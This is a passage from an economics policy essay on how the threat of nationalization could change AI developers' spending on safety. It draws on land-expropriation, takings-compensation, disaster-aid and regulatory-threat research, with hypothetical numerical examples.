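Chinese farming provides a close test of the durability result. *Hazards of Expropriation* (Jacoby, Li and Rozelle, 2002) studied villages in northeast China where local leaders occasionally took plots from some households and gave them to others. Farmers could use organic fertilizer, which improves the soil for four or five years, or chemical fertilizer, which works for one season. In the paper's model, a farmer applies organic fertilizer until its extra yield equals (r + δ + λ) times its cost, which is the rule above with κ at zero.

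The researchers estimated each plot's risk of changing hands from how long households had held their land, using a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 villages. The median plot had about an 11% chance of changing hands within a year. Farmers facing a higher risk used significantly less organic fertilizer, but the risk had no significant effect on their use of chemical fertilizer. Insecurity therefore acted "like a tax on investment", in the researchers' words, rather than discouraging farming in general. Nearly all the differences in risk were between villages, so something else about those villages could explain part of the result. However, the result held up when the researchers allowed for wealth, livestock, labour and how productive each village's land was.

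A state that took over an AI developer would inherit its safety research and could go on using it, just as a farmer who takes over a plot benefits from the soil the previous farmer enriched. Owners who expect a takeover cut work that would still have been useful to everyone else. For the Chinese farms, Jacoby and colleagues calculated that guaranteed tenure would bring only minimal gains in efficiency. That finding offers little reassurance about AI, because safety work mostly protects people outside the company, and a calculation based on crop yields doesn't include benefits to outsiders.

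In the farm model, farmers who expect the risk to rise put back less organic matter than the soil loses, even if the risk is still low. A developer that expected a takeover to become more likely as its models improved would have the same reason to let its stock of safety research run down.

### What market value leaves out

The threat of nationalization would not reduce safety spending if the state paid owners what the work was worth to them, but American law makes that unlikely. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally measure it by market value. PastPaperHero's case summary *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* defines market value as the cash price that a voluntary sale would have fetched when the government took the property.

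In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that market value was enough compensation for a nonprofit that ran summer camps on land the government wanted, even though the camps served a charitable purpose. The government had offered $485,400 as the market value, while the nonprofit had asked for the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere, about $5.8 million.

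According to the National Academies, market value also generally leaves out legal fees, moving costs, and personal losses that are real but subjective. *Taking Compensation Private* (2006) describes the result as a gap between the Constitution's promise to pay for the owner's full loss and the courts' practice of awarding only market value.

An AI developer's market price includes the benefits of safety work only if buyers can see them. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on a technique that makes a disastrous failure much less likely. If the company stayed private, its owners would benefit over the years by avoiding lawsuits and shutdowns. At the time of a takeover, most of those benefits are still in the future, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether the technique works, so the price may be the same as if the company had never done the research. A special clause paying for the work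 would run into the same difficulty because the work is non-contractible. In that case, κ is close to zero even though the state pays full market value.

Some safety work does affect the price. A buyer would probably pay more for a developer whose model weights were demonstrably secure, since stolen weights would give rivals the product. The owners would then recover part of the cost of that security in a takeover. But κ could be low for every asset if the state dictates the price, as the government largely did with its stake in Intel. Even work that buyers value may then earn the owners little.

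### The tilt towards capabilities

Capabilities are much easier to price than safety research. A buyer can test how well a model writes software, count its paying customers and estimate next year's revenue. Suppose that the last dollar a developer spends on safety and the last dollar it spends on capabilities are each worth $1.00 to the owners, with the same r and δ as before. The owners then come to face a 30% takeover hazard, and they expect the state to pay the full private value of capabilities but nothing for safety research. The last dollar of safety spending is now worth 50 cents to them, while the last dollar of capabilities spending is still worth $1.00. If safety and capabilities compete for the same processors or engineers, managers have a reason to move them from safety to capabilities.

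The tilt toward capabilities does not depend on the state underpaying overall. Senator Sanders's bill would take half the stock without payment, so the owners would keep half the remaining benefits of all the company's work if the business carried on as before. In the example, κ would be 0.50 for both safety and capabilities, and a dollar of either would be worth 75 cents. A full purchase at market price would leave the owners much better off but would favour capabilities more, because the price would include them but not hidden safety work.

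An expected takeover without any compensation would reduce both safety and capabilities spending, but even then it could reduce safety spending more if capabilities become obsolete faster than safety research. With a takeover hazard of 30% a year, a product improvement that rivals will match in about a year loses 21% of its value, while safety research with a five-year useful life loses half.

Economists have found a related problem with compensating landowners. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing leads to efficient investment and paying them in full does not. Owners who expect full payment for a building have no reason to consider that the government may soon demolish it to build a road, so they invest too much in land that is suitable for a taking (*Land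 Use Incentives*).

This result only partly applies to AI. The state would take over a developer to use its models, so spending on capabilities would not be wasted the way a demolished building is. Paying no compensation would also leave owners with nothing for lasting safety research, which they might otherwise have been paid for. But compensation still changes what owners choose to build, and covering only one kind of asset pushes them towards that kind.

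Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the original result, finding that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But in Miceli's model, landowners authorize how much land the government acquires. Shareholders in an AI company would not have that control over a takeover, so the original result is the better guide to their incentives.

Insecure ownership can also slow the development of capabilities. Bohn and Deacon found that countries with less secure property rights had less forest cover but explored for and extracted oil more slowly. People can cut down trees with little equipment and sell the wood before anyone takes the land, while an oil field needs years of expensive investment before it produces oil. Training a frontier model is more like developing an oil field. If owners expected little compensation for computing clusters and models,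 they might build fewer of them, and progress would slow overall even as spending tilted towards capabilities. Releasing a finished model is closer to cutting down trees, since most of the money has already been spent. The prospect of an uncompensated takeover would give owners a reason to release the model without delaying for further testing, so they could collect revenue while they still owned it.

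### Accident prevention under a shorter horizon

Much safety work protects the company from an accident that could destroy it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a survival motive for this work, drawing on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. When a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets, so they may take more care than the current assets alone would justify. An expected takeover weakens this motive because some of those future profits would have gone to the state.

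With no risk of takeover, a company that earns its owners $80 billion a year forever is worth $800 billion to them at a 10% discount rate. A measure that lowers the annual chance of a company-ending accident by one in 1,000 is therefore worth $800 million a year. With a takeover hazard of 5% a year and no compensation, the company is worth $533 billion to them and the measure is worth only $533 million a year. If the measure costs $600 million a year, the threat of takeover is enough to make the owners drop it.

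Paying owners for the whole company restores most of their motive to prevent accidents, since an accident would destroy the payment too. If the owners expected $600 billion in a takeover, the company would be worth $733 billion to them and they would keep the safety measure, though they would also have less reason to avoid a takeover. A state that pays well for a healthy company can therefore encourage accident prevention without rewarding owners for alignment research that isn't reflected in the company's market price.

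The survival motive may favour safety less in AI than in other industries. Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat to survival than an enormous legal claim after an accident. Managers of these start-ups already have a reason to put speed ahead of care. Since they never had a strong safety incentive, a shorter horizon does not remove one.

Timing also matters for harm that takes years to appear. A flaw that a developer leaves in a model today might not cause an accident for five years. With a takeover hazard of 5% a year, the state has a 22% chance of owning the company by then. If the state had already paid the old owners and taken on the company's liabilities, the old owners would escape the cost of the accident. A contract that made them pay for earlier mistakes would prevent this, though tracing an accident to a decision made years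 before could be difficult.

### Charity hazard

Owners may also take less care if they expect the government to bear the losses from an accident. Economists call this charity hazard. It can arise whether the government rescues the company, pays its victims or cleans up the damage. According to Trout, it arises because governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Governments usually don't charge for this implicit insurance, so a careless company pays no more for it than a careful one.

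Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $200 billion loss by one in 1,000. Owners who would bear the whole loss pay for the measure because it saves them an average of $200 million a year. If they expect the government to cover 60% of the loss, their saving falls to $80 million, less than the measure costs, so they drop it. The public is worse off because the measure would have prevented $200 million of expected harm each year.

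Charity hazard can affect frontier AI only if a possible accident is large enough to force the government to respond and the industry looks important enough to save. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. Trout considers the second increasingly likely to be met as politicians of both parties treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay premiums in advance, but the reasoning does not depend on that remedy.

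A takeover could rescue a developer. The state might buy the company after an accident at a price that ignored much of the damage, or take on claims that would have bankrupted it. Owners who expected this would worry less about accidents, but they would have no such reassurance if they expected the state to seize the company without paying. In a similar point about regulation, Trout argues that a bailout becomes less likely to the extent that a major AI accident would provoke a backlash against the industry. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that governments can be fairly strict. The companies relied on public emergency services, but Trout concluded from a cursory look at the case that they ultimately received little charity.

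Flood insurance provides the most direct evidence of charity hazard. In *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (2021), Landry, Turner and Petrolia studied 548 households on the US Gulf Coast that were unlikely to have received disaster aid before. They found that households expecting government grants for home repairs were 25% to 42% less likely to hold flood insurance. Careful and careless households might expect aid for different reasons, so the researchers used past aid spending and local political representation to isolate the effect of the expectation. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?* examined actual grants and found that a $1,000 rise in the average grant in a US ZIP code reduced average demand for cover there by up to $6,000.

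Safety spending is more like raising a house above flood level than buying flood insurance, because it is meant to prevent damage rather than shift the cost to somebody else. The evidence on whether expected aid discourages such precautions is mixed. Landry and colleagues cite research in New York City in which homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their homes. In Germany, *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* finds that homeowners in flood-prone areas who expected state aid bought less insurance but had more physical protection.

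These findings support the idea that expected aid reduces what people set aside to pay for losses, but give weaker support to the idea that it makes people less careful. Homeowners also want to prevent floods for reasons that aid doesn't remove, including their own safety. Shareholders in an AI developer share some of the danger of a catastrophe, but they are less exposed to an ordinary accident that injures customers or strangers, so an expected rescue could affect them more.

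### Work that never paid the owners

Profit-seeking owners would not fund safety work with no private return even if their company were secure, so an expected takeover cannot reduce their spending on it. Much the same is true of work with a small return. If b is 0.03 in the example, a dollar of work is worth 10 cents without a threat and 5 cents with an uncompensated 30% hazard. Both values are below a dollar, so the owners would not fund the work in either case.

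The threat of takeover changes funding only for projects near the margin, which greatly limits its effect. In the example, a 30% hazard affects only work with b between 0.30 and 0.60. Owners refuse work below that range even if the company is sure to stay private, and they still fund work above it. At a 5% hazard, the range shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.35. Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety projects fall in either range.

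The research that would lose the largest share of its value may already have the lowest private return. Trout notes that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and that its results spread easily to other companies. A developer that discovered a better way to control AI systems would bear the whole cost, while rivals could copy the method and gain much of the benefit. The 75% loss in value for permanently useful research is therefore a poor guide to how much safety spending would fall.

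The loss is more serious for lasting work that earns the owners money, such as research that makes a model both safer and more reliable for customers. Some of this work could be profitable enough to fund if the company were sure to stay private, but not if the state might take it over. The same could be true of security systems that last for years if the owners expected the state to pay a low price for the company.

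With compensation, the threat of takeover could also increase spending on work that the owners would otherwise ignore. When b is 0.03, the threat raises the work's value to them if the state promises more than 10 cents for each dollar's worth still in use. If it promised a full dollar, a 30% hazard would raise the value from 10 cents to 55 cents. That is still too little to justify the spending on profit alone, but it could be enough for a project with some other source of support. It would be difficult to decide what counts as a dollar's worth. Paying according to cost would reward developers for spending on research whether or not it worked, and they could relabel ordinary product development as safety to collect more.

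## When does an expected takeover raise safety spending?

If officials are less likely to take over a careful developer, safety work helps the owners keep their company. They may then pay for safety work even when it doesn't attract customers or prevent lawsuits. The takeover hazard λ then falls as the developer spends more on safety, although some safety work may raise it.

### What a lower hazard is worth to the owners

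Suppose a developer earns a profit of π (pi) a year before safety spending and spends s a year on safety. The hazard is λ(s), which falls as s rises. The owners' discount rate is again r, and their compensation is C. Let V be the company's value to them while it is still private, allowing for the chance of a later takeover. In each year of private ownership they earn π − s and have a chance λ of receiving C. Adding up all future years, as for a single piece of safety work under a fixed hazard, gives

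V = ∫₀^∞ (π − s + λC) e^(−(r + λ)t) dt = (π − s + λC)/(r + λ).

To find the best level of spending, multiply both sides by r + λ, so that (r + λ)V = π − s + λC, and consider one more dollar of s. The hazard changes by λ′(s), a negative number. When V is already as large as possible, a small change in s doesn't alter it, so the left side changes by λ′V and the right side by −1 + λ′C. Setting the two equal gives

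−λ′(s)(V − C) = 1.

Safety spending is best for the owners when the amount by which the last dollar reduces the hazard, multiplied by the uncompensated loss, equals one dollar. If the product is larger, they gain by spending more.

A hypothetical developer makes a profit of $75 billion a year before safety spending, spends $5 billion a year on safety, expects compensation of $100 billion and has a discount rate of 10%. At a hazard of 10% a year, the company's value V is (75 − 5 + 10)/0.20 = $400 billion, and the uncompensated loss is $300 billion. Spending another $1 billion a year on safety that lowers the hazard from 10% to 9% is worth about $3 billion a year and raises the company's value to about $411 billion. The owners should keep adding to the safety budget until another $1 billion a year lowers the hazard by only a third of a percentage point.

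At a hazard of 50%, V is $200 billion and the uncompensated loss is $100 billion. The same extra $1 billion just breaks even, because owners who expect to keep the company for about two years, rather than ten, have less to protect. The table shows what a one-point cut in the hazard is worth to owners at other levels of hazard and compensation.

| Compensation ($ billion) | Hazard 5% | Hazard 10% | Hazard 20% | Hazard 50% |
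|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.7 billion a year | $3.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 100 | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 400 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no threat of a takeover, the company would be worth $700 billion. Owners who expect that much in compensation won't pay to prevent a takeover. If they expected more, they would want it to come sooner.

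Owners therefore have little reason to spend on safety when a takeover seems unavoidable, but even a high hazard can sometimes be reduced. In the table, $1 billion is assumed to lower the hazard by one percentage point whether it starts at 5% or 50%. If the same money instead cut the hazard by a tenth of its starting level, the reduction would be worth about $3 billion a year at a hazard of 10% and about $5 billion at 50%.

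Which assumption fits better depends on why a takeover has become likely. If the hazard has risen because war is near, safety work can remove no more of it than before, and the motive to spend on safety weakens. Safety work may be able to remove much more of the hazard when a run of accidents has frightened officials, but it would have to show results quickly. At a hazard of 50%, a developer has only a 37% chance of still being private after two years, so a programme that takes that long to reassure officials will probably come too late.

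### Firms that act first to forestall regulation

Economists have studied a similar motive in firms that expect regulation. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, modelled a monopolist that can make regulation less likely by holding down its price. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates and extends their model. Each of N legislators can propose a bill that would regulate the firm permanently. Proposing it costs a legislator K in time and effort. If anyone proposes it, every legislator enjoys a benefit B, which reflects the public's gain from regulation. Each would prefer a colleague to do the work, so each acts only some of the time. The chance that at least one of them proposes the bill is

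L = 1 − (K/B)^(N/(N − 1)).

With two legislators and a benefit twice the cost, the chance of regulation is 75%. If the firm lowers its price until the benefit is 1.25 times the cost, the chance falls to 36%.

In Saglam's version, the firm's value has the same form as V above, with its value under regulation in place of C. Glazer and McMillan showed that a threatened monopolist always charges less than one that faces no threat. Saglam's simulations produce the same result when legislators don't know the firm's costs. They also show that inefficient firms hold down their prices the most, sometimes below the price the regulator would set.

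*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who can agree on voluntary cuts in pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose cuts. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to larger cuts, and if the probability is high enough, the cuts may reach the best level for society. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who also think that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

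A stronger threat of takeover does not always raise safety spending. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) describes an industry that first decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organize and lobby for more. If they do, both sides lobby the government, which sets a required level, and the firms then compete to sell their products. Organizing and lobbying cost money, so consumers will accept smaller cuts than they could win in a political fight. Firms that act together can cut just enough to keep consumers from organizing.

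If organizing is so expensive that consumers would never lobby, the firms have no reason to cut pollution voluntarily. As organizing becomes cheaper, they have to offer larger cuts. But if it becomes too cheap, satisfying the consumers may cost more than fighting them, and the firms may abandon voluntary cuts. AI developers could likewise abandon voluntary safety spending if officials demanded so much safety work that it would cost the owners more than losing the company.

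Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in American industry. Factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the reductions. A new federal law had made companies report their releases, and the government published the figures, which helped environmental groups campaign. They found that releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where a larger share of the population belonged to conservation groups. Because pollution might itself affect who joins such groups, they estimated membership from each state's education, voting and other characteristics.

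The pattern fits the theory, but membership is an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. Companies in states with many environmentalists may also have faced pressure from customers, employees and neighbours. The fall in releases therefore shows that firms may act before the law requires it, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from fear of regulation.

### How a takeover differs from regulation

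In these models, a firm makes regulation less attractive by giving the public some of what regulation would achieve. Safety spending can make a takeover less attractive in the same way only if officials want the takeover to improve safety. If they want the profits, which is one aim of Senator Sanders's proposed fund, a safer company with the same earnings is just as attractive. If they want a model for military use, a reliable one may be more attractive. Safety spending can therefore lower only the part of the takeover risk that comes from officials' fear of harm.

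In Segerson and Miceli's model, a polluter that reaches an agreement no longer faces the threat of the legislation. An AI developer would find it much harder to rule out a takeover, because one administration might promise to leave the company alone and the next might change its mind. The owners would have to keep spending on safety year after year to make a takeover less likely, and the threat would remain. They would have less reason to spend if other factors made a takeover nearly certain anyway.

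A developer also loses more than a polluting firm if it fails to prevent government intervention. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, when firms cut pollution voluntarily and the government regulates them anyway, the cuts they have already made count towards the required total. The firms also still own the cleaner factories. A developer that fails to prevent a takeover loses its safety research along with everything else.

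### A threat shared by several developers

Suppose four developers like the one in the example face a single government decision to take over all of them or none. The hazard is 10%, and each developer's extra $1 billion a year lowers it by 0.25 percentage points. Each would gain 0.0025 × $300 billion = $0.75 billion a year from its own spending, which is less than the $1 billion it would spend, so none spends the money. If all four did, the hazard would fall by a full point and each would gain $3 billion for its $1 billion. Each developer would like the other three to pay, which economists call a free-rider problem.

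Maxwell and colleagues find that free-riding makes it harder, but not impossible, for an industry to forestall regulation. Firms that cannot coordinate still make some voluntary cuts when each knows that regulation will follow if it doesn't do its part. However, they can forestall regulation in fewer circumstances than firms that act together.

The problem also changes if officials want the industry to meet a fixed target. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and earn $64. If one firm meets the target alone by cutting its emissions to 6 units, it earns $84 while the other still earns $100. The first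 firm earns less than the other but more than it would under the tax, so it pays for the whole reduction.

Something similar could happen among AI developers. Suppose officials would lower the hazard by one point only if the four developers together spent another $4 billion a year on safety. Each would gain $3 billion a year from the lower hazard, so two of them might spend $2 billion each while the others spent nothing. Neither of the two would stop, because it would lose $3 billion to save $2 billion. But if nobody had started, no developer would pay the full $4 billion alone to gain $3 billion. In Dawson and Segerson's example, too, nobody may act if the target is strict enough.

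Evidence on what reassures officials suggests that they may expect every company to take part. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, and an earlier version of the paper (2017) reported it only when nearly all of them did.

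The experiments concerned environmental rules, and officials worried about a national emergency may be harder to reassure. If they do respond in the same way, though, no developer can leave the spending to others, because the effect is lost if even one company doesn't take part. Each of the four would spend its $1 billion if it trusted the other three to do the same. But a single developer that doesn't expect to be worth much, or doesn't believe the threat of nationalization, could hold back and leave the others with no reason to spend.

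Maxwell and colleagues think competition law should let firms coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts. They find that consumers who accept such cuts instead of lobbying can be better off than if the firms had done nothing and a political fight had followed. The main condition is that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. The case for letting AI developers agree on safety spending is similar, but it depends on the public being able to judge the agreement. Otherwise the developers could settle on a cheap programme that looked reassuring.

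Developers would behave differently if the government planned to take over only one of them. Suppose it would choose whichever company seemed most dangerous, and that $1 billion of safety spending would lower a developer's own takeover hazard by one point and raise each of its three rivals' hazards by a third of a point. The developer would gain $3 billion a year and each rival would lose $1 billion. All four might then spend the money, even though the total takeover hazard would stay the same. Their owners would be worse off, but the public would have safer systems.

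### Delaying a takeover or softening its terms

Safety spending could also raise C. A developer that had kept its systems secure and its records in order might negotiate a better price, or persuade the state to take a minority stake instead of the whole company. If compensation rises with s, the rule for the best level of spending becomes

−λ′(s)(V − C) + λC′(s) = 1,

where C′(s) is the extra compensation from another dollar of annual safety spending. The first part is the gain from delaying the takeover and the second is the gain from better terms.

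As the hazard rises, owners gain less from trying to prevent a takeover and more from improving their compensation. If better compensation were the only gain, another $1 billion a year of safety spending would have to raise it by $10 billion to pay for itself at a hazard of 10%, but by only $2 billion at 50%, because the owners are likely to collect the money sooner. Owners who think a takeover is nearly certain may therefore stop paying to prevent it and start preparing the company for sale. They would favour safety work that a buyer could check, such as protection of the model weights.

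Better compensation also weakens developers' motive to delay a takeover. In the example, raising expected compensation from $100 billion to $400 billion halves the value of a one-point cut in the hazard, whatever the hazard is. A government that wanted developers to fear a takeover enough to behave carefully would have to make sure they would lose something in one, but that would also discourage lasting research.

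### Seizing control without buying the company

Compensation might be low even if the government obeyed the constitutional rule that it must pay for what it takes. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government need not take the whole company. If a company had 100 million shares worth $2 each, taking them all would cost about $200 million, but taking 51% would give the government control for about $102 million. Control might cost much less if some shares carried votes but no claim on the company's profits.

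Anthropic plans to have two shares of this kind. A trust will hold a Class T share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim to the company's economic value. The government could run the company by seizing only those two shares. Porcaro thinks a court would probably award some compensation for control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic has been seeking for its public offering.

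Ordinary shareholders might struggle to claim compensation. They would still own their shares, and a court might not treat a fall in the price as a taking if the government kept the business running. Anthropic's directors can already put its public purpose ahead of shareholders' returns, and its prospectus warns that the trust may act against other shareholders' financial interests. A government that used the trust's powers could argue that investors had accepted this risk.

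The plan would be legally novel, and Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks engineers might leave. Shareholders could argue that the president needed approval from Congress, and a court might reject paying for control separately from the rest of the company. Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely soon but that a government might take the risk in an emergency. Other developers are similarly vulnerable because minority shareholders control them. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock but can appoint the whole board, and Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares.

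Ordinary shareholders' loss from a takeover would depend mainly on how the government ran the company. If state control reduced the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 30%, they would lose $420 billion, and any payment for the two control shares would go to the trust and the founders' company instead of to them. Cutting the annual chance of a takeover by one percentage point would then be worth about $4.2 billion a year to them. If the government ran Anthropic much as before, shareholders might lose little and so have little reason to pay to prevent a takeover.

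Seizure might also be more likely if it were cheaper, since Congress would not have to find more than a trillion dollars. In the earlier example, lowering compensation from $100 billion to nothing raises the value of a one-point cut from $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion a year at a takeover hazard of 10%. If the lower price also doubled the hazard to 20%, the value would fall to $2.3 billion. Weak protection for owners therefore does not necessarily make them more careful, even though they would lose more in a takeover.

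### Promises not to nationalize

Some proposals would give developers stronger protection. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that private companies with investors from around the world should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign investors to sell. It could still regulate them, including by blocking unsafe products or stopping development until a company met the government's safety and security standards.

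Bostrom thinks investors need such promises because AI companies could become more exposed to a takeover than defence contractors. Contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs. Bostrom therefore wants many influential people, at home and abroad, to own shares so that they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

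Other measures would make a seizure harder. Companies could put data centres and model weights in several countries, or hold some intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries. A group of countries could hold cryptographic keys that American data centres needed to run, so that enough members acting together could shut them down if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom would spread the data centres only as far as security allowed. Each additional copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

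A developer can use these measures instead of safety spending to lower the hazard. If $100 million of lobbying would lower it as much as $1 billion of testing, a developer that cared only about profit would pay for the lobbying first. Bostrom also notes that fear of public resentment could give a company a business reason to provide free tools or education. These might make a takeover less likely without making the company's models any safer. An expected takeover can therefore lead a developer to spend heavily on defending itself, with little of that money going to safety.

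If everyone believed a government promise never to nationalize, developers would no longer have a reason to use safety work to lower the risk of a takeover. But owners would also expect to keep the benefits of lasting research, which would restore some of the safety spending that a fixed threat of nationalization discourages. In Bostrom's model, a regulator could still stop development, and a company that was sure to stay private would have more future profit to lose from a long stoppage.

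Partial reassurance could make developers more careful. If a promise lowered the hazard from 10% to 5%, and developers could lower it further by being careful, a one-percentage-point cut would be worth $4 billion a year to the owners in the example, up from $3 billion.

A conditional promise would give developers a much stronger incentive. Suppose the government tied takeovers to a safety standard, so that the hazard was 1% a year for a developer that met it and 10% for one that did not. The developer in the example is worth $400 billion if it ignores the standard and keeps spending $5 billion a year on safety. It would be better off meeting the standard at any cost below $32 billion a year. But the government would have to keep its word through changes of administration, and the standard could reward only work that officials could check.

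## Which kinds of safety work does the threat favour?

If officials can credit only safety work they can check, the threat of nationalization changes which work a developer does as well as how much it spends. Published safety frameworks, outside audits and good benchmark scores can all reassure officials. Repairing an internal monitoring tool or quietly abandoning a launch usually cannot, because officials never hear about it. A developer could therefore spend more on safety without making its systems safer.

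### Rewarding the work that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

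In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer pays α (alpha) for each unit of measured output. If the measure is exact, the best rate of pay is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on the measured task raises the cost of the next unit of effort on the unmeasured task, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises that same cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work.

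Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth $10 million but displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, which is worth $30 million a unit. The best rate for the measured work is then $10 million − $15 million = −$5 million a unit, so the employer should discourage it even though it is useful. If the extra unit instead made the unmeasured work easier and added half a unit of it, the best rate would be $10 million + $15 million = $25 million a unit.

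Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can move effort freely between tasks. They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. A bonus would lead the builder to hurry and neglect details that nobody can write into the contract. The model also fits evidence from the electronic components industry, where firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents if they found individual sales hard to measure.

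A lower risk of takeover rewards a developer as a wage would. For the hypothetical developer with $300 billion to lose, cutting the annual risk by one percentage point is worth $3 billion a year. If officials respond to a published audit but not to an abandoned launch, only the audit can bring the developer that reward.

The threat can divert effort from hidden safety work only if the developer was already doing some. The fixed-wage result likewise depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Owners who care only about profit fund little hidden work, so they have little to divert. A developer that does a lot of it, to attract researchers or because its directors value safety, could divert more if the threat rewards only visible work.

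### A team of 100 researchers

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, with v of them on visible work and h on hidden work. Without safety work, the chance of a serious accident would be 10% a year. Visible work lowers it by 0.2√v percentage points and hidden work by 0.6√h points. The owners gain 30√v million dollars a year from visible work and 40√h million from hidden work. They gain the most by assigning 36 researchers to visible work and 64 to hidden work, which lowers the accident risk to 4.0% a year.

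A takeover threat then increases the owners' gain from visible work, from 30√v to about 53√v million dollars. Their best split becomes 64 visible and 36 hidden, and the accident risk rises to 4.8%.

| Case | Visible | Hidden | Risk removed (points) | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 36 | 64 | 1.2 + 4.8 | 4.0% |
| Threat, same team | 64 | 36 | 1.6 + 3.6 | 4.8% |
| Threat, 33 recruits in the new proportions | 85 | 48 | 1.8 + 4.2 | 4.0% |
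| Threat, 80 recruits, all on visible work | 144 | 36 | 2.4 + 3.6 | 4.0% |
| Threat, same team, visible work helps hidden work | 64 | 36 | 1.6 + 4.8 | 3.6% |

The developer would need a third more researchers to return the risk to its old level, or 80% more if every recruit went into visible work. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on hidden work being more effective. If both kinds removed the same amount of risk per researcher, moving from 36 and 64 to 64 and 36 would not change the risk.

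The only assumption that changes in the last row is that hidden work lowers the risk by 0.1√v × √h points instead of 0.6√h, so it becomes more effective as the visible team grows. With 36 visible researchers, hidden work has the same effect as before, because 0.1 × √36 is 0.6. With 64, the 36 hidden researchers remove as much risk as 64 did when 36 were visible, and the risk falls to 3.6%. But if the threat drew more than about 76 of the 100 researchers into visible work, the risk would again be above 4.0%.

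Each assumption is realistic for some work. Researchers who spend a month raising a benchmark score cannot spend that month investigating a model's odd behaviour, and both jobs may need the same processors. But a system that records everything a company's AI agents do can serve both outside auditors and the company's own researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, describes at length how the company monitors its own use of its models. A developer that has to publish such an account has a reason to improve the monitoring.

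### Predictions for the five kinds of spending

The threat of nationalization encourages spending on visible safety work because developers want to reassure officials. Work with long-term benefits loses the most when owners expect to be gone before those benefits arrive. Together, these effects suggest whether spending on each kind of safety work would rise or fall.

| Kind of spending | Can officials see it? | How long does it last? | Likely change |
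|---|---|---|---|
| Product safeguards | Largely, by attacking the model | Months | Up |
| Securing model weights | Partly, by inspection | Years | Up |
| Testing and disclosure | Yes | Until the next model | Up the most |
| Long-term alignment research | Hardly | Potentially many years | Down |
| Delay and forgone computing power | Only if announced | Depends on the danger avoided | Public restraint unclear, quiet restraint down |

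The threat of nationalization should increase spending on product safeguards, because officials can test a filter and the owners recover most of its cost quickly. The extra money would tend to go to defences against attacks that testers already know about. Officials would give developers no credit for a safeguard against a failure that nobody has yet thought to test.

The prediction is clearest for testing and disclosure, which the threat should favour. Test reports are easy to show to officials, and developers need new ones for each model anyway, so the prospect of being nationalized soon does little to discourage this work. How much the reports improve safety depends on how hard the company looks for bad results and whether it acts on them.

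The threat of nationalization works against alignment research, because much of it is slow and hard for outsiders to see. A developer could make some of it visible by publishing papers, but that would favour topics that produce papers quickly.

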